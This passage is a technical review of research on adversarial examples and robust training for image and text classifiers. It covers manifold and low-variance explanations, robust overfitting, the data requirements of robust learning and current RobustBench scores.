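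Shamir and colleagues looked for this geometry in real networks. While they trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell in the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated, as expected from the two phases. They also approximated the image manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. PGD confined to off-manifold directions needed only slightly longer perturbations than unrestricted PGD, but PGD confined to the manifold needed much longer ones. The on-manifold attacks visibly changed the images, for example by shortening an aeroplane's wings to make it look like a bird.

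Most of an attack lies off the manifold, but this is less surprising given that most of a random perturbation would too. If the manifold had 100 dimensions, 97% of a random perturbation's squared length would be off it. The autoencoder also discards faint detail that varies between photographs, so an attack along a predictive low-variance direction would count as off-manifold. Shamir and colleagues link the off-manifold directions to non-robust features and regard the two accounts as complementary. This can't be strictly right for a flat manifold, because a feature that predicts the labels of clean images must vary between clean images.

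Published criticism has mostly addressed manifold explanations in general. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) object in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that such explanations cannot be complete, because Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) also found adversarial examples on the manifold. Mouton reports that Stutz and colleagues also found that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, and that they regarded the on-manifold ones as plain generalisation errors. A defender of the dimpled manifold could therefore accept the objection and claim to explain only off-manifold attacks. Shamir and colleagues say their main open problem is explaining why attacks so often transfer between networks.

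### Intrinsic dimension in vision and language networks

Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*, use the manifold to explain why adversarial training affects some networks differently from others. It typically makes image classifiers much more robust but reduces their clean accuracy. Encoders, language models such as BERT that turn a text into a vector for classification, gain less robustness but lose little or no accuracy. The paper argues that training on off-manifold examples improves robustness, that training on on-manifold examples improves generalisation, and that the layer attacked determines which kind of example the attack produces.

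*Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes the measurements. For each layer, the researchers estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activations from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours. In I dimensions, a fraction r^(−I) of the points have a second neighbour more than r times as far away as the first, so half the points have a ratio above 1.41 if I is 2, but above only 1.035 if I is 20. The researchers then divided the estimate by the layer's width. They estimated how far an adversarial example lay off the manifold by reconstructing its activations from the leading principal components of clean activations and measuring the error.

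In three vision networks and three decoders (language models that generate text, such as LLaMA-2), the relative dimension was lowest in the early layers, and attacked examples were furthest off the manifold there. In the encoders BERT and RoBERTa, the last layers had the lowest relative dimension and the largest errors. This led to a method that attacks the layer with the lowest relative dimension instead of the input. In BERT, the method attacks the final vector before the class scores and freezes everything before it. The table gives clean accuracy and average accuracy under three attacks that replace words.

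| Training of BERT | AG News, clean | AG News, attacked | IMDB, clean | IMDB, attacked | Yelp, clean | Yelp, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.5% | 34.2% | 92.2% | 8.7% | 97.0% | 8.0% |
| Attack on the first layer | 95.1% | 47.1% | 93.2% | 32.6% | 95.6% | 10.6% |
| Attack on the last layer | 94.6% | 73.5% | 92.2% | 67.4% | 97.0% | 75.9% |

On Yelp reviews, robustness to one of these attacks also rose steadily as the researchers moved the training attack from the first layer to the last, while clean accuracy stayed about the same.

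These results support the practical advice better than the explanation. Moving the attack to a later layer changes the share of off-manifold examples, but it also changes which weights can adapt and how directly the perturbation affects the class scores. A cleaner test would compare on-manifold and off-manifold attacks of equal strength at the same layer. The evidence that on-manifold examples improve generalisation is weaker still. Attacking the first layer raised BERT's clean accuracy on two datasets but lowered it on the third, and Altinisik and colleagues rely partly on earlier work to support the general claim.

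The measurements also can't distinguish the manifold account from the low-variance one. Altinisik and colleagues define the manifold by its leading principal components, so "off-manifold" means "along low-variance directions", whether or not those directions help predict the class. Since training could change only the end of the network, most of the gain in BERT must have come from using existing features differently, as in the linear models.

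### How many dimensions a network assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues measured a different set, made up of all the inputs that a network assigns to a given class with more than 90% probability. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for that class. To sample from it, they start with random pixel values and follow the gradient that raises the class's probability until it passes 90%.

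They estimate the set's dimension with the nearest-neighbour method and with the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances of the samples along their principal components. Four equal variances give a ratio of 4, while variances of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.6. The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% clean and 0% robust accuracy, and about 10 for the photographs in a single class.

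In a comparison of 18 networks, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose. A network that Wong and colleagues had trained with single-step attacks had 43.2% robust accuracy and ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. One with 71.1% robust accuracy had ratios of 140 for horses, 133 for dogs and 80 for deer, and its samples from these classes looked like the animals. Nearly all samples from less robust networks looked like noise. The distances to the set from random starting images and from real photographs both grew as the ratio fell. ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

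Salvatore and colleagues conclude that a set with so many dimensions is close to every image, so an attacker only ever needs a small perturbation to reach it. In their simplified model, where the set is an ellipsoid, each added dimension lowers the expected squared distance from a random point by about 1/6, until the ellipsoid's size also starts to affect the distance.

Dimension may be a symptom of fragility rather than its cause. If a network confidently classifies noise as a frog after only a slight change, the samples are still nearly random noise, which has an almost full participation ratio. The ratio and the distance then both depend on how much the search had to change its starting point, so they would change together whatever made the network fragile. The 90% threshold adds to the effect because it is stricter for robust networks than for standard ones. Robust networks typically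 give only 60–70% probability to the right class on test images they classify correctly.

The comparison with human perception is also uneven, because the figure of 10 describes how photographs vary rather than which images people can recognise. A person still recognises a frog after someone adds faint noise to every pixel, so the set of images that people call frogs extends in all 3,072 directions too.

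Salvatore and colleagues argue that non-robust features can't explain why the whole set contracts in robust networks. Linear models partly support this argument. A linear classifier is confident about everything far enough beyond a flat boundary, whatever its weights, so samples that start from noise would keep nearly all their dimensions. But a deep network that no longer responds to faint patterns may become confident only once the search has produced something like an object, and such images vary in fewer ways. The samples' frequencies are consistent with this explanation for deep networks. Samples from standard networks had about equal power at all frequencies, like white noise, while samples from robust networks had relatively more power at low frequencies, as photographs do.

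### Where the manifold and non-robust-feature accounts disagree

The two accounts make opposite predictions about training on relabelled adversarial examples. In the two-weight model, suppose an attacker changes the second input of every point to suit the opposite class, and a new classifier is trained on these points with swapped labels. On real data the second input is zero again, so its weight has no effect. Any weight on the first input has the wrong sign, so the classifier misclassifies everything. But networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained on perturbed photographs with shifted labels agreed with the true labels more often than with the shifted ones, as the feature account predicts.

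Shamir and colleagues explain the result by the dimples in the decision boundary. Suppose the first network's boundary passes one unit below the cats and one unit above the dogs. The attack moves cats down two units and dogs up two units, and their labels are swapped. If the new network's boundary then passes one unit above the shifted cats and one unit below the shifted dogs, it is where the old one was and classifies real photographs correctly. However, a flat boundary at the height of the original sheet would also separate the shifted images, with twice the margin, and it would be useless on real photographs, which all lie at that height. The model does not explain why training would produce the dimpled boundary rather than the flat one.

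The transfer of attacks between networks is also evidence against leftover weights as the main cause. Two networks with different random starts have unrelated leftover weights, and in 2,856 dimensions the cosine between two unrelated directions is typically about 0.02. An attack built from one network's leftover weights should therefore barely affect another network. But Crawford and colleagues found that nearly all successful attacks at a budget of 8/255 also affected other networks.

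Clean accuracy is less decisive evidence. Robust networks usually lose some accuracy, which favours the feature account, because giving up useful features lowers accuracy and removing leftover weights does not. But sharp bends in the decision boundary around deep dimples could also lower accuracy.

Some attacks exploit flaws specific to one network, including the attacks Nakkiran designed not to transfer and many ordinary PGD attacks with small budgets. These flaws don't have to lie off the data manifold, but a network that responds arbitrarily to directions without data would have such flaws.

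## How robustness depends on the amount of training data

A classifier can be much more robust on its training images than on new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a wide network against PGD on CIFAR-10 until it fitted the attacked training images. It classified 87% of clean test images correctly but only 47% of attacked ones, about 50 points below its accuracy on the attacked training images. The model of low-variance directions can't explain this gap, because in that model the learner knows the two distributions exactly.

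### Why a robust classifier needs more examples

Schmidt and colleagues studied two Gaussian classes with the same variance in every direction. The classes are centred at θ and −θ, where θ has length √d, and the standard deviation along each input is at most a constant times d^(1/4). A single example is then enough to train a linear classifier with less than 1% clean error. The classifier's weights are the example multiplied by its label.

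Suppose each example has 10,000 coordinates, every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, and the standard deviation is 5. If the learner sees one example, the noise in each weight is typically five times as large as the true value. These errors mostly cancel when the classifier sums over the coordinates, and it gets more than 99.9% of clean examples right. An l-infinity attack lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, in which the errors don't cancel. With ε = 0.5, the attack lowers the score by about 20,000. The average clean score is 10,000, so almost every answer becomes wrong. If the learner averages ten examples, the attack lowers the score by about 7,500 and robust accuracy is about 99.6%.

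In general, averaging gives a robust classifier once the number of examples reaches a constant times ε²√d. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples, no learning algorithm can do much better than guessing. For a fixed ε, sixteen times as many input dimensions therefore require roughly four times as many examples.

In the worked example, the standard classifier and the most robust one are the same when data are unlimited, so enough data would make standard training robust. The low-variance explanation implies that this would not happen for photographs, because the fragile directions do predict the label and more data would only strengthen the evidence that they do. More photographs would not help on the manifold account either, because they would lie on the same surface and give training no information about the unused directions.

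The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on which features the classifier can compute. In a second model, each input is a list of +1s and −1s, and each entry matches its class's pattern slightly more than half the time. As in the first model, one example is enough for clean accuracy, but linear classifiers need many more for robustness. However, a classifier that first rounds each entry to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so it needs only one example to be robust. Schmidt and colleagues found that adding a thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of MNIST images needed for robust training.

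### Robust overfitting

Under standard training, test accuracy usually keeps improving, or at least doesn't fall, long after a network has fitted its training set. But Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that, with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy peaked shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, halfway through training, then fell while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. They called this robust overfitting. The decline is gradual and occurs under the same attack, unlike the sudden collapse of single-step training.

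| Dataset and l-infinity budget | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Stopping training early recovers the lost robustness. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images to decide when to stop, and the network they obtained was within 0.2 percentage points of the best robust accuracy seen during training. With early stopping, plain PGD training did as well as TRADES, a well-known later method whose published result had also relied on an early checkpoint.

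Weight decay, an l1 penalty, blanking out a patch of each training image, and blending pairs of training images did no better than early stopping. Wider networks reached higher robust accuracy but still lost much of it by the end of training. Only extra data clearly helped. With 500,000 additional images, labelled by a standard network, the best robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 rose from 53.3% to 59.8%. Its accuracy fluctuated widely during training, but Rice and colleagues saw no severe overfitting.

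### Memorising the attacked images

Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, attribute the gap between robustness on training images and robustness on new ones to memorisation. A classifier can give the stored label inside the ball around each training image and answer like a standard network everywhere else. It is then accurate on clean test images and perfectly robust on the training set, but fragile on new images. Storing N images with D inputs each takes roughly N × D extra parameters. They proved that for some distributions a network that is robust on new inputs needs a number of parameters exponential in D, so memorising can take far fewer parameters.

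They also proved that adversarial training can produce a network that classifies clean images well but resists attacks only on its training images. In their model, an image has one patch with a class signal and other patches with random noise. The attacker can shrink the signal to almost nothing but can't change the noise. Suppose the signal has strength 10, the attack reduces it to 0.1, and the network's output grows with the cube of a patch's strength. The attacked signal then contributes a millionth of what the clean one does. The network quickly learns the signal well enough to classify clean images, but to lower the loss on attacked images further, it has to fit the noise, which is different in every image. Robust training error therefore approaches zero, while robust test error stays at about one half or more.

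In a simulation with 20 training examples, the network had 98.5% clean accuracy, and its robust accuracy was 100% on the training set and 17.5% on new inputs. The 17.5% should be compared with a maximum of 50% for any classifier, because the simulated attacker could cancel the signal completely. Memorising the training examples was also easier than it is under PGD, because the simulated training attack could not change the noise, whereas PGD can change any pixel.

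Networks seem able to fit some training images only by memorising them. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trained 60 networks of each of four designs, using six methods and ten random seeds. All 60 ResNet-18 networks misclassified the same 5,217 training images when each was most robust. For the larger WideResNet-34-10, the number was 1,559, so whether an image is unlearnable depends partly on the network's capacity.

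Lee and Chung studied networks that learn from a robust teacher network's probabilities instead of from plain labels. In their model, a teacher that is confident about the unlearnable images makes the student fit them by memorising their noise, which eventually outweighs the robust signal. If the teacher is unsure about these images, the student doesn't have to memorise the noise. This explains why a more robust teacher sometimes produces a less robust student. On real images, the teacher's uncertainty about the unlearnable set predicted the student's robustness well.

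If memorisation causes robust overfitting, more data should reduce it, because each additional image takes up capacity and pushes training further towards patterns that recur. The results of the experiment with 500,000 extra images are consistent with this.

### Losing features that classes share

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* gives a different explanation. Wheels help distinguish cars and trucks from the other eight CIFAR-10 classes, but they also raise the score for "truck" when the picture shows a car. Early in training, the network learns such shared features because they lower a high loss. Once the loss is low, the extra score for the wrong class keeps it from falling further, so the network comes to rely on features that belong to only one class, such as the shape of a car's roof. This lowers the training loss but leaves less evidence for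 the correct class when an image is attacked.

To measure the change, the researchers looked at the last layer, which multiplies each feature's activation by a weight for each class and adds up the products. They averaged each class's products over attacked test images of that class, and the resulting list is the class's attribution vector. The class attribution similarity (CAS) is the sum of the cosines between the vectors of different classes, ignoring negative cosines. For example, if wheels, a car roof and a cargo bed contribute (2, 1, 0) to "car" and (2, 0, 1) to "truck", the cosine is 0.8. If wheels contribute only 0.5 to each class instead of 2, the cosine falls to 0.2.

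| Training budget | CAS, best checkpoint | CAS, end | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 31.3% | 28.1% |

At a perturbation limit of 2/255, where robust overfitting is mild, CAS hardly changed between the best checkpoint and the end of training. The drop in CAS that accompanies stronger robust overfitting also appeared with l2 attacks, in a vision transformer and on two other datasets. Training on a teacher model's probabilities prevented most of the drop. The researchers' explanation is that these soft labels reward the use of features that classes share.

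These are correlations, and memorisation could also produce them, because a network that recognises training images by their individual details no longer needs features such as wheels. The paper's theorems concern a linear model with three classes, where each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two. All features have mean μ and standard deviation σ when present. Minimising the paper's robust loss gives a class's own feature a weight proportional to μ − 2ε and a shared feature a weight proportional to μ − σ/√π − 2ε, or zero if that is negative. The σ/√π term arises because the loss counts only the strongest rival class, the one that the shared features happen to rule out least well. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the shared features get zero weight once ε exceeds 0.36, although a positive weight would make the classifier more robust.

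This calculation averages over the whole distribution, so unlimited data would not bring the shared features back. It also doesn't model a training set or stages of training, so it can't by itself produce a gap between training and test accuracy. The verbal account does allow the amount of data to matter, because extra data keep the training loss higher, which might delay the point at which the network drops shared features. Still, memorisation explains more directly why extra data help, and why a confident teacher can do harm even though its labels are soft.

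### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

With very few examples, adversarial training can be worse than standard training even against the attack it trains on. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) proved this for attacks aimed directly at the class signal. In its model, the first input is r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other, and the other inputs are noise. The attacker can change only the first input, by less than r/2, so the sign of that input always matches the class. If there are fewer examples than noise inputs, the error under attack rises steadily with the perturbation size ε used in training.

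In an example with r = 12, there are 50 training examples with 1,000 inputs each, and the noise has standard deviation 1. With so few examples, some combination of the noise inputs also separates the training set, with a margin of about √(999/50) ≈ 4.5. The maximum-margin classifier weights the signal and this combination in proportion to their margins, 6 to 4.5. Adversarial training with ε = 4.5 reduces the signal's margin to 1.5 but does not change the noise combination's margin, so the proportion becomes 1.5 to 4.5.

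| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Almost 100% | 98% |
| Adversarial, ε = 4.5 | 98% | 69% |

The attack makes the one useful input look less useful than noise that happens to correlate with the labels. With enough examples, the noise can no longer separate the classes, so the harm should disappear. An ordinary l2 ball doesn't cause this problem, because the attacker can also exploit any weight the classifier puts on the noise.

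Clarysse and colleagues found the same pattern in photographs of birds pasted onto random backgrounds, where the attacker could darken or brighten the bird. Adversarial training lowered robust accuracy with fewer than 200 images and raised it with more. With 20 images, it made predictions slightly less likely to change under attack, but it increased errors on clean images by more. On small subsets of CIFAR-10, training against black masks of 2 by 2 pixels was also harmful, and searching harder for the worst mask increased the harm, contrary to the usual advice to train against the strongest available attack.

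### How much data robustness might need

Prach and Lampert showed that the extra data requirement can be very large. In their construction, all inputs but the last are +1 or −1 at random. The label is an arbitrary function of these inputs, so learning its value for one combination gives no information about any other. The last input is tiny, and its sign equals the label. A standard classifier can use the last input alone, but an attacker can set it to zero. With 23 inputs, the first 22 have 4.2 million possible combinations, and 50,000 training examples cover at most 1.2% of them. A learner that must be robust has to guess the label for the rest, so its expected accuracy is below 51%, although a perfectly robust classifier exists.

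Photographs are much more regular than an arbitrary function, but Prach and Lampert found some of the same structure when they projected CIFAR-10 images onto principal components. A standard network reached about 85% accuracy from the components after the first 512, which account for only about 2% of the variance, but only 43% from the first 16, which account for 72%. When they removed only the components between these two groups, standard training still reached 86%, but robust accuracy was 35%, even at a small l2 budget of 36/255. This is good evidence for the low-variance explanation. It also suggests that robust training needs more data because an attacker can cancel the low-variance components, so the network has to learn from higher-variance ones that are harder to generalise from.

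Prach and Lampert used networks whose outputs can never change by more than their inputs do, so they could certify robustness without running an attack. These networks had enough capacity to fit the CIFAR-10 training set almost perfectly even at an l2 budget of 1, but they did much worse on test images. Doubling the number of training images raised certified accuracy by about five points, while extra computation helped much less. At that rate, each further point requires more additional images than the last.

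### Synthetic images and the limit near 90%

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers now generate more with diffusion models. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 500 million samples, mostly synthetic. It reached 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, up from a previous robust accuracy record of about 71%. With the same training compute as the previous record-holder, a network less than a third the size did almost a percentage point better by training on more images. Training on synthetic images alone still gave 71.7% robust accuracy.

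They fitted the loss of many such networks with the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images and E is the loss that remains however large both become. Better synthetic images lower E. With good images, N and D should grow at about the same rate. But even with unlimited perfect images, the fit predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, while their best network took just over 10²¹. An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude is bound to be rough.

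To find out what sets the limit, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best network. They got about 64% right. If people would get every other attacked image right, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted limit. The team judged that 727 of the images no longer showed their original class, because they had either become ambiguous or clearly showed something else. Excluding these images raised the network's robust accuracy to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%.

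The agreement between the two figures may be partly luck, since there were only three labellers and the extrapolation was so long. Accuracy can in principle exceed 90%, because Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images of different classes lie far enough apart for a nearest-class rule to recover the original label, even if a person can't. But a classifier whose judgments match people's should fail on such images, so a perfect score on this test is not a sensible goal.

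More training data seems to improve robustness less without adversarial training. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in data was associated with a 3.2-point drop in the success rate of attacks, and a tenfold increase in the number of weights with a 13.4-point drop. The attacks were visible changes, such as masks and altered styles, made without access to the network, so the result may not apply to perturbations within a norm ball.

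### Current scores and the cost in clean accuracy

Bunzel's comparison with standard networks covers four benchmarks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. The table gives averages as of July 2026, except for the last column.

| Benchmark and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy lost | Highest clean accuracy of any robust network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
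| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 95.2% |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 85.2% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 81.5% |

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 75.3%. A chart caption in Bunzel's paper gives 64% as the best robust accuracy on ImageNet, but that figure is doubtful because the paper's chart captions don't match its tables on CIFAR-10. The ten most robust ImageNet networks average 77.9% clean accuracy, while the best standard network reaches 91.0%.

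The loss is largest on CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10. Either a shortage of data or the greater difficulty of telling 100 classes apart could explain this. The figure is also partly an artefact of comparing some networks that had different architectures. Where Bunzel could find a standard network with exactly the same architecture, the loss on CIFAR-100 was 14.0 points.

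On CIFAR-10, clean and robust accuracy have risen together. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean accuracy in 2017, and today's most robust network has 93.6%. If adversarial training reduced clean accuracy only by making networks give up useful but fragile features, as in the Gaussian model, more data could not have recovered any of the lost accuracy. Larger networks and better training methods also contributed to the gain, so these scores can't show how much of it came from more data.
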